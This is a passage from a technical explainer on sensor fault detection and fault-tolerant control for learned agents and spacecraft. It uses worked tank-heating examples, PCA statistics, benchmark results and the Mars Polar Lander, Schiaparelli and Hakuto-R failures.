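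As a second safeguard, the software was supposed to ignore the leg sensors until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, about a minute after the legs had unfolded. It then tested each sensor and disregarded any that was still reporting contact. By then the false signal had ended, so the sensor passed the test. But the software had stored the earlier "touchdown" and never cleared it. Since the sensor had passed and the lander had reached the required altitude, the software acted on the stored result and shut down the engines. JPL calculates that the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

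The design called for two independent conditions before shutdown, contact and low altitude, but the software did not require both to hold at the same time. The engineers working on the next lander fixed the fault with one line of code that resets the stored result before each new check.

The testing had gaps that the previous section's advice would have covered. Engineers had simulated a sensor stuck on, and the software handled it correctly, but nobody had tested a brief signal. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. A fault tree drawn up before the landing included premature shutdown, but the contractor's description of the software reassured the reviewers. Engineers found the error only when one of them, testing the next lander, pressed a "touchdown" button too early,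 released it, and was surprised to see the engines cut out later.

A detector for a learned agent can fail in the same way. If it stores a warning while the agent is starting up, or while a camera is adjusting to the light, designers need to decide when the warning expires. But if the software clears the alarm as soon as one reading looks normal, an intermittent fault may never last long enough to register as a fault.

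### Checking many sensors together

Predicting each reading from physics is hard in a chemical plant with dozens of sensors. Engineers can instead use principal component analysis (PCA) to learn from healthy data how the readings usually vary together. PCA finds the direction in which the combined readings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Engineers keep the first few directions, which describe normal changes in the plant, and treat the rest as noise.

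Let x be the list of current readings minus their averages, usually rescaled so that each sensor has the same variance. P is a matrix whose columns are the directions kept, and λᵢ is the variance of healthy data along direction i. Two statistics then describe each new set of readings:

- T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ, where t = Pᵀx. This measures how far the readings have moved in the usual directions.
- Squared prediction error, SPE = ‖x − Pt‖². This measures how badly the readings break the usual pattern.

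Suppose the tank's target changes from time to time, so that the true temperature varies around 80 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Thermometers A, B and C then mostly rise and fall together, and PCA keeps only the direction of that shared movement, which has variance 3 × 4 + 0.25 = 12.25. Each limit in the table is set so that healthy readings exceed it 1% of the time. The entries leave out random error.

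| Readings of A, B and C relative to 80 °C | T² (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| +4, +4, +4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| −4, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 10.7 |
| +10, +10, +10 | 24.5 | 0 |

The first row is ordinary hot water. In the second, A reads 4 °C low. SPE catches this easily, but a range check would miss it. T² alone would miss it too, because a 4 °C drop in one thermometer shifts the readings only slightly along their usual direction of variation. The third row could be very hot water or a common-cause fault affecting all three thermometers, and neither statistic distinguishes the two. A common-cause fault that added only 4 °C to each reading would look like the first row and raise no alarm.

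### How feedback hides a fault

The agent reacts to the faulty reading, which changes the water temperature and can remove the evidence of the fault. The examples so far have left this out by treating the temperature as independent of the fault.

Suppose thermometer A reads 1 °C high, and the controller adjusts the heater until the reading averages 80 °C. The water cools to 79 °C and the thermometer reads 80 °C, as it did before the fault. The only visible change is that the heater power falls from 300 to 295 watts, which would also happen if the room were 1 °C warmer.

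The plain policy from the first section hides most of the fault. The water settles at 79.2 °C and the reading at 80.2 °C, with most of the change in the first hour. A sudden bias is therefore easiest to detect when it starts, before the controller has responded. With drift there is no such moment, because the controller corrects each small error as it appears and the reading never moves far from its target.

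A detector can still find the fault if it uses the agent's actions as well as its readings. At 295 watts in a 20 °C room, the tank model predicts 79 °C. The thermometer reads 80 °C, so the residual stays 1 °C however long the controller runs. This method requires accurate values for heater power and room temperature, and a prediction that doesn't restart from the faulty reading.

The same effect appears in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and that is now a standard test for fault detectors. It has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs, mostly valves. Russell, Chiang and Braatz (2000), in *Fault Detection in Industrial Processes Using Canonical Variate Analysis and Dynamic Principal Component Analysis*, ran it for 48 simulated hours per fault, with each fault starting after eight hours. In one case, the temperature of the condenser's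 cooling water changed suddenly. The plant's controllers brought most measurements back to normal in about ten hours, and both PCA statistics, T² and SPE, then fell below their limits, although the fault remained. Over the whole faulty period, each statistic missed about three-quarters of the samples.

Canonical variate analysis, which models how past inputs and measurements affect later measurements, kept detecting this fault. The fault still showed in the data because the controllers were holding the plant steady with a different flow of cooling water. But no method in the comparison reliably detected three other faults. PCA missed more than 97% of the samples from these faults because they hardly changed the averages or the variation of the data.

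Neural networks have since become common on this benchmark. Many of them learn from labelled examples of the same faults they later have to recognise, and few real plants have such examples. A high score is also little evidence that a network can detect sensor faults, because the faults with published descriptions are changes in the plant, such as altered feeds and sticking valves, rather than wrong readings.

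### Detectors for learned policies

Detectors for learned agents mostly check whether the agent is in a situation unlike its training, which is called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a "safety wrapper" that compares the agent's behaviour at runtime with the behaviour it learned.

Some of these detectors look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing current readings with those from healthy runs, for example by the Mahalanobis distance, which has the same form as the chi-square test above. Others look for a mismatch in the dynamics. They learn to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, then measure the residual. The first kind can miss a frozen camera, since each image looks normal on its own. The second kind should catch it more easily, because the image stays the same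 while the robot moves.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including walking robots, a Moon lander and a video game. They trained ten policies per task. The faults were noise, dropout, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a faulty time step above a healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5.

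| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | fit of forward and backward predictions | 0.958 |
| PEDM | residual from an ensemble of learned models | 0.917 |
| Forward reconstruction | residual from one learned model | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | how unusual the readings are | 0.827 |
| CUSUM | accumulated distance from average readings | 0.740 |

The new method, ACTI, learns to predict the next state from the current one and the current state from the next. It then scores how unusual the difference in fit between the two predictions is. Mittag and colleagues recommend a version with only the forward model, which did about as well on AUROC and raised its alarms sooner. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps helped much more than including the action. Averaging raised AUROC by 0.040 at medium fault severity, while including the action added 0.010.

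That last figure probably understates the value of knowing the action. The sensor faults were again edits to recorded runs, so feedback could not mask them, and knowing the action helps least in that case.

CUSUM's low score is also consistent with the tank example, where it added up residuals from an accurate prediction. In the benchmark, it added up how far each reading was from its average in healthy runs. A lander's height and speed change a great deal during a normal flight, so normal motion accounts for much of the sum.

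ACTI, the best score in the table, still flags 12.8% of healthy steps when its limit is low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones. For an agent that acts once a second, that is nearly eight false alarms a minute. A deployed system would need a higher limit or a longer persistence check, and either would slow detection.

A simpler detector can sometimes detect noise better. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only the average of each sensor's last ten readings and how similar the latest reading is to the others. They tested this on a pole-balancing task and a robot arm, with sensor noise in which each error depends on earlier ones. Their detector's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, and was higher than PEDM's in 11 of the 12 tests. In pole balancing, it reached 0.90 on noise that reduced the agent's reward by only 1%, so a detector can pick up some faults before they do much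 harm. When each error in the arm's readings depended on the previous two, PEDM scored between 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Aljaafari and colleagues argue that detectors based on prediction error miss patterns that extend over several steps.

All these methods are weak at detecting slow drift, and there is little evidence on it. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the earlier benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, one fault gradually changed how far the Moon lander moved at each step, so the drift was in the physics rather than in a sensor. The table shows how many steps, out of a possible 334, the detector with the best AUROC took to raise an alarm.

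| Fault | Best AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Gradual drift in the physics | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delay | 0.697 | 323 |

The detector in the last two rows is PEDM. It is slow partly because its alarm limit is cautious, set at the highest score seen in healthy test data. Another detector, based on statistics of recent readings, caught the drift after 81 steps but had a lower AUROC of 0.799. The later comparison of 15 detectors left drift and delay out of its main scores because neither could be set up reliably in all six tasks. Aljaafari and colleagues mention an older benchmark with sensor drift, but their own sensor tests use only noise.

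Learned detectors will probably do even worse on sensor drift, because most dynamics detectors predict the next reading from the current one. If a thermometer reads 81 °C when the water is at 80 °C, the model predicts about 81 °C, and the next reading agrees. The detector can therefore pick up only changes in the bias, and a drift of 4 °C a year is too slow to show up in an average over 20 steps.

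Detecting such a drift requires a reference that the faulty sensor doesn't influence. This could be a physical model that runs without the sensor's readings, an occasional calibration against a known temperature, or a second sensor. In the tank, comparing hourly averages of A and B would be enough. Each average has a random error of less than 0.01 °C, so a gap of 0.1 °C would stand out. At 4 °C a year, A would drift that far in about nine days.

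## Working out which sensor has failed

Suppose thermometer A in the heated tank reads 76 °C and thermometer B reads 80 °C. Random error almost never produces a gap that large, so at least one of them is faulty. But the gap is the same whether A reads 4 °C low or B reads 4 °C high, so it doesn't show which one is faulty. Averaging the readings doesn't help, because 78 °C is wrong in both cases.

A third thermometer usually shows which of the two is wrong. If C also reads 80 °C, A is probably faulty, since otherwise B and C must have developed the same error. A physical model can provide the same check without extra hardware. Here the tank model predicts 80 °C, which also suggests that A is faulty.

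### Medians and votes

The simplest way to use three thermometers is to give the agent the middle reading, or median. If the cable to thermometer A comes off and the software fills in 0 °C, the average of the three falls to about 53 °C, but the median stays close to 80 °C. This works however wrong A is, and nobody has to decide that A is faulty.

With three working thermometers, the median is slightly less accurate than the average, with a standard deviation of 0.34 °C compared with 0.29 °C. When A reads far too low, the median is always the lower of B and C, which is 0.28 °C below the true temperature on average.

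For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is two-out-of-three voting. A safety switch might cut the heater when at least two of three thermometers read above 95 °C, so that no single thermometer can turn the heater off by sticking high or keep it on by sticking low. Mars Polar Lander used a one-out-of-three rule for touchdown, so a false signal from one sensor was enough to indicate a landing.

Voting on temperatures also requires a tolerance, which is how far apart two readings can be and still agree. If A, B and C read 78, 80 and 82 °C and the tolerance is 3 °C, B agrees with both A and C, but A and C disagree with each other, and the vote can't be used to tell which of the two is wrong.

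The software around a vote can also be faulty. On 7 October 2008, one of three units that measure airspeed and orientation on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending brief false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how the flight computers responded by pitching the aircraft down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The computers compared all three units' values for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. FlightGlobal explains that when the values differed too much, the computer kept using the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. Spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get past this check, so a test with a single spike would probably not have exposed the problem. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit can't affect it.

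### When one cause disables several sensors

Suppose each thermometer has a probability p = 0.01 of being silently wrong at some point between inspections, and the vote fails if two or more are wrong together. If the faults are independent, the vote fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 34 times better than a single thermometer. Now suppose a tenth of each thermometer's faults come from a cause that strikes all three, such as a calibration mistake or a failing power supply. The common cause has probability 0.001, and each thermometer's separate faults have probability 0.009. The vote fails with probability

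0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012

The vote is now only about eight times better than one thermometer, and four-fifths of its failures come from the common cause. Adding more thermometers of the same kind hardly helps:

| Arrangement | Failure probability, independent faults | Failure probability, a tenth of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
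| Three out of five | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

The one-tenth share is illustrative, but the table shows why that share matters more than the number of sensors. The calculation also slightly overstates the risk from independent faults, because if A reads too high and B too low, the median is still C's correct reading. A shared calibration mistake is more likely to push every reading in the same direction.

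If C were a different type of thermometer with its own power supply, a fault shared by A and B would show up as a disagreement with C. A and B would still outvote C with the wrong temperature, so when the sensor that disagrees is the only one of its type, the software should check the majority reading against the physical model before dropping that sensor.

### Matching patterns of residuals to faults

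With several residuals, engineers can work out in advance which ones each fault would disturb and then look for that pattern. The table below applies this method to thermometers A and B and the tank model. The agent orders a steady 300 watts, the model assumes a room at 20 °C, and the entries leave out random error.

| Cause | A − B | A − model | B − model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads 4 °C low | −4 | −4 | 0 |
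| B reads 4 °C low | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| A and B both read 4 °C low | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Heater delivers five-sixths of the power ordered | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Room is 10 °C colder than assumed | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The first two rows each have a unique pattern, so these residuals can isolate a fault in either thermometer. The last three rows share a pattern, and the size of the residuals doesn't separate them either, since a room only 4 °C colder would match the third row exactly. A meter on the heater's power supply and a thermometer in the room would distinguish all three.

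This method can identify the right cause only if that cause is on the list. If the lid comes off and the tank loses heat faster, both thermometers will read lower than the model predicts, and software limited to these five causes will pick one of the last three.

### Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R

Two landers have crashed because their software mishandled a disagreement between measurements, in one case accepting a false measurement and in the other rejecting a true one.

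The European Space Agency lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the inquiry's findings. The lander's software calculated its orientation by adding up rotation rates from an inertial measurement unit. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the unit could measure, which triggered a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed a constant rotation at the highest measurable rate, although the lander was swinging back and forth. Engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer, and the calculated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

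The error then spread to the altitude. The software multiplied the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become an altitude of −3.9 km. Because the altitude was negative, the software released the parachute early. It then switched off the thrusters after three seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

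The software had detected the disagreement, as a check between the radar and the inertial unit failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had assumed that the radar would be the cause of any mismatch, and they knew that the lander couldn't land without it. So when the time limit passed, the software used the radar anyway and combined its readings with the wrong orientation, which nobody had planned to check.

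The lander had enough information on board to find the error. Altitude can't be negative, and it can't drop from 3.7 km to below ground in a second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the surface, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down. The inquiry board thought that the software could have used the radar to estimate the tilt, and that the lander might still have landed safely. It also found no sign that the inertial unit was broken. The unit's accelerometers confirmed the fast rotation, so the rotation was real and exceeded the sensor's range.

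The Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander, operated by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023. ispace (2023) explains that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a crater rim, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The reading was correct, but it differed so much from the expected altitude that the software treated the sensor as faulty and blocked its data from then on. The lander slowed to less than one metre per second as planned, but when its estimated altitude was zero, it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

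The company had included the filter to protect the lander from a faulty altitude sensor. The filter might have worked at the original landing site, which SpaceNews describes as a plain with few craters. But ispace changed the site after the main design review in 2021, and its simulations didn't adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

### Trusting or rejecting a surprising reading

A strict filter would have rejected Hakuto-R's true altitude, and a loose one would let through readings from a broken sensor. Neither setting is right everywhere, because it depends on how likely the surprising reading is if the sensor works. Bayes' rule gives approximately

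odds of a fault = (chance of a fault × chance that the fault gives this reading) / chance that a working sensor gives this reading

Suppose an altitude sensor has a 1% chance of failing during a descent, and 1% of those failures would look like a sudden rise of 3 km. The chance of a failure that looks like this is then 1 in 10,000. Over a plain, a real rise of that size might have a chance of one in a million, so the odds are 100 to 1 that the sensor is faulty. On a route that crosses a 3 km cliff, a real rise is almost certain, so the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that the sensor is working. The change of landing site made a real rise the more likely explanation for the reading, but the filter stayed the same.

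Designers can also make rejection temporary. After the lander passed the crater rim, a working altimeter would have shown it descending at the speed its other instruments indicated. Few broken sensors would do that, so several minutes of such readings would have been a good reason to trust the altimeter again. A Kalman filter can do some of this automatically. While it has no readings to correct its prediction, the variance p grows, and so does the expected variance S of the residual. A residual of the same size is then less surprising, and the filter may eventually accept the reading.

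Checking whether one error would explain all the evidence is useful before accepting or rejecting a reading. On Schiaparelli, a faulty radar would have explained the failed check, but not how the lander could receive echoes from the ground if it was upside down, as its orientation estimate implied. An error in that estimate explained both the failed check and the echoes. On Hakuto-R, the estimated altitude of zero conflicted with the lander's continued descent.

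### Telling a sensor fault from an actuator fault or a changed environment

Suppose a walking robot commands its knee to bend by 20 degrees and the knee sensor reports 14. The sensor may be wrong, the motor may be weak, or the foot may be caught in mud. The robot should ignore the sensor if it is wrong, but in the other two cases that would mean discarding a correct reading.

Some diagnostic rules distinguish sensor faults from actuator faults less reliably than they appear to. *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025) compares the actual effect of a spacecraft's movement with the predicted effect. A ratio above 1 indicates an actuator that moves the craft too far, and a degraded sensor gives a ratio below 1. But by the paper's equations, an actuator that moves the craft too little also gives a ratio below 1, so a ratio of 0.7 could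 mean either fault.

In some cases no calculation can separate the causes. If the tank has one thermometer with a constant bias b, its reading y is T + b. Substituting this into the tank model gives

yₙₑₓₜ = y + [P − 5 × (y − (room temperature + b))] / 41,900

This is exactly the equation for a healthy thermometer in a room b degrees warmer. A thermometer that reads 4 °C low in a 20 °C room behaves the same as a correct one in a 16 °C room, whatever the heater does. A sudden bias can be detected when it starts, because the reading jumps faster than water can cool, but a slow drift can't be detected this way. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves more generally that no fixed linear combination of the outputs and their rates of change can isolate a fault at a moment when its effect overlaps with the combined effects of other faults and disturbances.

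A learned policy makes diagnosis harder because there are no written rules to consult and because its reactions to a fault change the readings from other sensors. If a false gyroscope reading makes a robot stagger, its joint-angle and foot-contact sensors also give unusual readings, even though they are working.

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the faulty sensor on a simulated four-legged robot, Go2, without looking inside its fixed walking policy. They first fitted a simpler model that predicts the policy's commands as a repeating stride plus a separate contribution from each sensor. When a command was far from its usual value for that point in the stride, they added up how much each sensor had pushed it in that direction and treated the sensor with the highest total as the suspect.

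They then corrected the suspected sensor's readings, either by replacing them with the average healthy reading for that point in the stride or by subtracting an estimated bias. The table compares ways of choosing which sensor to suspect.

| How the suspect was chosen | Correct, of 37 faults | Robot walked, of 640 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Most unusual readings | 8 | 248 |
| Boosted trees that predict the commands | 5 | 277 |
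| Stride plus sensor contributions | 27 | 429 |
| Gradients from inside the policy | 33 | 408 |
| Researchers supplied the answer | 37 | 451 |

The sensor with the most unusual readings was usually not the faulty one, and repairs based on that choice left the robot walking slightly less often than no repair. The boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, predicted the policy's commands on healthy runs as accurately as the stride model but found only five faults. A model can evidently imitate a policy well without identifying which sensor is responsible for a bad command.

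The 27 correct answers overstate what a robot could do in service, because the method used data from 16 faulty runs for each fault, and the robot fell in many of them. Ziegler and colleagues also chose ten of the faults after seeing early results, although the method did nearly as well on the rest, finding 19 of the other 27. When the method had to detect and repair faults within a single run, the robot walked in 382 runs. The method raised no false alarms in 64 runs without a fault, some of which included a hard push. This is encouraging evidence that it can tell pushes from faults, but 64 runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

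A more basic limitation is that the method could only name a sensor as the cause, even if a motor had weakened and the robot's commands had become abnormal. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a network to recognise actuator faults, but not sensor faults. The network uses a recent history of readings because a single reading often isn't enough.

### Diagnosing faulty actions

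*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, AAMAS 2026) formally defines the actuator version of the problem. The diagnoser receives the policy, a simulator of the environment and a sequence of observed states. A consistency function scores, from 0 to 1, how likely the policy would be to produce this sequence if every action worked. A score at or below a chosen threshold means that something has failed, and a diagnosis is a set of faulty actions that would explain the observations.

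How hard it is to identify the fault depends on what else is uncertain. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, the simulator predicts each next state exactly, and the first mismatch identifies a faulty action. In a random environment, an unexpected state may be due to chance. If the fault is intermittent, the diagnoser has to consider at every step both that it occurred and that it didn't, so a run of 200 steps has 2²⁰⁰ possible histories. Knowing only how actions should work is enough to decide what to replace, but a model of each fault can also help to update the policy.

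To test diagnosis methods, Natan and colleagues recorded policies in seven simulated tasks, including pole balancing, a taxi game and Pong. The faults they introduced replace the policy's action with another one, either at every step or at random. The paper defines the diagnosis problem but doesn't report how well any method does on these recordings.

The benchmark also leaves out false readings. If the policy orders a taxi north and the recorded position moves east, the action must have failed, because the recording is correct. On a real vehicle, the position sensor could be wrong instead. Testing for this would take new runs with the sensor faults active, because adding false readings to existing recordings would not show how the policy reacts to them.

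### Acting to test a sensor

An agent can sometimes tell two explanations apart by taking an action whose result would differ between them. Suppose the tank's water has settled at 70 °C with 300 watts ordered, and either the heater is delivering only five-sixths of that power or the room is 10 °C colder than assumed. Doubling the order to 600 watts for ten minutes would warm the water by 4.1 °C if the room is cold but only 3.5 °C if the heater is weak. One-minute averages of the readings are accurate to about 0.06 °C, so the difference would be clear.

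A similar test finds a thermometer that is stuck but still noisy, which a check for frozen values misses. Heating at full power for a minute warms the water by about 1 °C, so a reading that doesn't rise is suspect. The learned policy has to be switched off during such tests, or it may cut the heating and spoil them.

*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a method for choosing these actions. Each candidate fault has its own Kalman-type filter, which predicts the next reading. Diagnosability is the average squared gap between the predictions for the true fault and those for the most similar alternative, relative to their uncertainty. If it is zero, more data won't help identify the fault unless the actions change. The method picks the action that maximises the geometric mean of the gaps between all pairs of candidates. This mean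 is zero if any pair is indistinguishable, whereas an ordinary average could still be high because another pair is easy to separate.

The test used a simulated Mars satellite with reduced turning force about one axis. With ordinary pointing commands, the diagnosis was wrong more than 45% of the time, even with long records. Commands chosen to distinguish the faults quickly reduced this error rate. All the candidate faults affected how the satellite moved, and its sensors always worked, so the result supports active testing in general but not yet for sensor faults.

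Their other experiment, with two water tanks, shows the danger of an incomplete list of candidate faults. In a fifth of the runs, the true fault wasn't on the list. A version of the method that always had to choose from the list ended up wrong 20% of the time. The full method could reject every candidate, and its error rate fell close to zero as it used longer records.

Tests also have to be safe. Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* describes s-FEAST, an algorithm that a spacecraft runs when it receives unexpected data, to find faults in its sensors or thrusters. It simulates many sequences of test actions and their possible outcomes, then picks a sequence likely to reveal the fault without causing a collision. It estimates the spacecraft's position and its faults together, because an error in the estimated position can be mistaken for a fault, and vice versa. The Caltech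 team ran it successfully on a tracked ground vehicle and on a model spacecraft that floats on a cushion of air.

Sometimes an agent has no time to test which sensor has failed. In *On-Board Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Autonomous Proximity Operations*, Schulte and Spencer (2018) simulated a spacecraft approaching a container of Mars samples. If the container vanishes from the camera's view, the camera may have lost power, the container may be in shadow, or the spacecraft may have turned away. Far from the container, the software checks the possible causes one by one, for instance by turning the spacecraft to search the sky. During the final approach, it moves the spacecraft away before diagnosing the fault.

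As the equation above shows, heating the tank cannot reveal a constant bias in its only thermometer. Detecting the bias requires a known reference, such as a bath of melting ice at 0 °C. Robots have some references built in. For example, a gyroscope should read almost exactly zero while the robot stands still, so a few seconds of standing would expose a bias of 0.3 radians per second. A bias of that size stopped Go2 from walking in all 16 of its test runs.

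## Training a controller to work with missing or wrong readings

An agent that has identified a failed sensor still needs a way to act without it. Its policy takes a number from every sensor as input, so something must replace the missing reading. Engineers can fill in a constant or a prediction, train the policy with some sensors missing, give it a memory of earlier readings, or adapt it after the fault.

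### Filling the gap

Suppose the tank's plain policy, which changes the power by 20 watts per degree of error, now uses the average of thermometers A, B and C. When all three work, it still holds the water at 78 °C in a room at 10 °C. The table shows the temperature at which the water settles if some fail and software fills in their readings.

| Value filled in | Only A dead | All three dead |
|---|---|---|
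| 0 °C | boils | boils |
| 80 °C, the usual average | 77.3 °C | 70 °C |
| Average of the working thermometers | 78 °C | not possible |
| Prediction from an exact model of the tank | 78 °C | 78 °C |

For rescaled readings, "filling with zeros" refers to the second row, not the first. It does little harm here while two thermometers still work. When all three have failed, the policy supplies a constant 300 watts regardless of the water's temperature.

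Replacing a missing value with an estimate is called imputation. Real models make errors, so imputation can work less well than the last row suggests, and the errors can grow because the policy acts on them. Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024) saw this in simulations of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*. They trained a network to predict a missing joint reading from the previous ten time steps. Its first five to ten predictions were accurate, but they became much worse around steps 15 to 20, as the robot struggled to balance. The robot fell after about 250 steps. The predictions probably worsened because bad ones led to unusual postures, which were rare in the network's training data. Using 50 steps of history or a network with memory made little difference in further tests.

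### Dropping sensors during training

Peri and colleagues propose sensor dropout, which means training the policy with randomly chosen sensors missing. For each batch of training data, they pick a random group of 1 to M − 1 of the M sensors, then drop each sensor in the group with probability p. At least one sensor always remains. The group contains half the sensors on average, so each sensor is missing from a fraction p/2 of the batches.

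The policy must also be able to accept incomplete input. Peri and colleagues use an encoder, a network that turns all the readings into one list of numbers for the policy. Joint angles and similar readings enter together, with zeros for missing readings and a yes-or-no flag for whether each sensor's reading is present. Each camera has its own small network. A transformer, a network that can take a varying number of inputs, then combines the results, so it can omit a dead camera. Peri and colleagues first gave each joint sensor its own input to the transformer, but even in the best configuration only one training run in five produced a working policy.

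The tests of single sensor failures used Walker, a simulated two-legged figure with seven sensors, on four tasks, which were walking and running, each forwards and backwards. With every sensor working, standard policies earned returns of 900 to 950. When zeros replaced the failed sensor's readings, the return for the most harmful failure was 5 to 20 times lower than for the least harmful one. Learned imputation narrowed this range, raising the worst returns but lowering the best. Policies trained with sensor dropout kept high average returns in all four tasks. On the simulated Cassie, filling with zeros failed completely, and imputation also did much worse than dropout.

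Peri and colleagues then removed one source of images from simulated robot arms, which normally had colour and depth images from two viewpoints. These are success rates in percent, averaged over the failures:

| Task | Standard policy, no fault | Trained to reconstruct missing images | New encoder without dropout | New encoder with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100 | 72 | 17 | 86 |
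| Pick up a household object | 83 | 62 | 18 | 79 |
| Stack cubes | 96 | 72 | 15 | 82 |
| Open a drawer | 81 | 70 | 19 | 79 |
| Open a door | 76 | 65 | 28 | 77 |

The encoder can accept missing images, but it is of little use unless the policy is trained with dropout. Policies trained this way kept about 70–80% of their normal performance when only one source of images was left.

Peri and colleagues disabled the shin and tarsus joint sensors in each leg of the real Cassie robot and told it to walk 2.43 metres at 0.25 metres per second, which should take 9.7 seconds. Each measured time is the average of two trials.

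| Failed sensors | Standard policy, filled with zeros | Policy trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s | 10.1 s |
| Left shin | fell | 9.3 s |
| Right shin | fell | 9.2 s |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 s | 7.8 s |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 s | 8.1 s |
| Both shins | fell | 8.7 s |
| All four | fell | 7.7 s |

The policy trained with dropout also completed a full turn on the spot with every combination of failures. In total, it had no falls in 24 runs with faults, so its failure rate for this mixture of faults is below about 12% with 95% confidence. A time of 7.7 seconds means the robot walked 27% faster than ordered, so the shorter times aren't better.

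Cassie could walk with all four sensors out, so their readings can't have been essential. The robot fell under the standard policy because that policy had learned to depend on them. The result may not extend to sensors that provide information the robot can't get elsewhere. Peri and colleagues never dropped the sensors on motorised joints, which the robot's low-level controller needs.

Dropout cost almost nothing on Cassie, where training took 70.1 hours instead of 70. Training on Walker took about three hours instead of one.

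### Choosing what to drop

Engineers also have to choose a dropout rate. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained policies to control the shape of the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). The policies use 114 magnetic sensors, which may fail, along with other measurements. At the start of each simulated run, the researchers dropped each magnetic sensor with a fixed probability and left it out until the run ended. They then tested the policies in simulation without the 33 magnetic sensors (29%) that were out of action in real experiments.

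A dropout rate of 30% gave an average shape error of 4.1 cm, compared with 5.4 cm at 10%. At 50%, the average fell slightly to 3.9 cm, but the policy lost the intended type of plasma configuration for some target shapes. A policy trained on exactly those 33 outages had an error of 3.4 cm, which was 0.7 cm lower than that of the 30% policy, which was prepared for any combination.

Sorokin and colleagues conclude that the dropout rate should match the real fault rate, but they trained only one policy at each rate. In a separate set of tests, their full method trained without dropout had an error of 4.0 cm on the same outages, slightly lower than with 30% dropout. It is therefore unclear how much dropout helped on these outages.

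Training with random dropout may also miss harmful combinations of faults. *Admissable* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) instead trained policies against an adversary that hides whichever readings would reduce performance most. On three simulated tasks, these policies withstood outages chosen by an adversary better than policies trained with random dropout. This training may be more cautious than necessary for accidental faults.

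For robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, dropout has been less successful as preparation for a total loss of images. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that DisDP, a method designed to make such robots rely less on any single camera, collapses when all camera input is lost.

### Giving the policy a memory

A policy with memory can use readings from before the outage. How long they stay useful depends on how quickly the world changes. If the tank's room suddenly cools to 10 °C and the heater stays at 300 watts, the last reading remains within 1 °C of the true temperature for about 15 minutes. For a running robot, a joint reading can be out of date within a fraction of a second.

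Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. They trained all the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, using eight random seeds for each. The simplest policy was a plain network that used only the current readings. Others, including the GRU, kept a running summary of past observations. The transformer policy stored recent observations and could draw directly on any of them.

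When all the sensors worked, the plain network often earned the highest return, because the current readings already contained nearly all the information needed to control the robot. The transformer was best only on HalfCheetah. With the random outages, in which each sensor worked about 61% of the time, the transformer had the highest median return on all four robots. The plain network's return fell the most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d.

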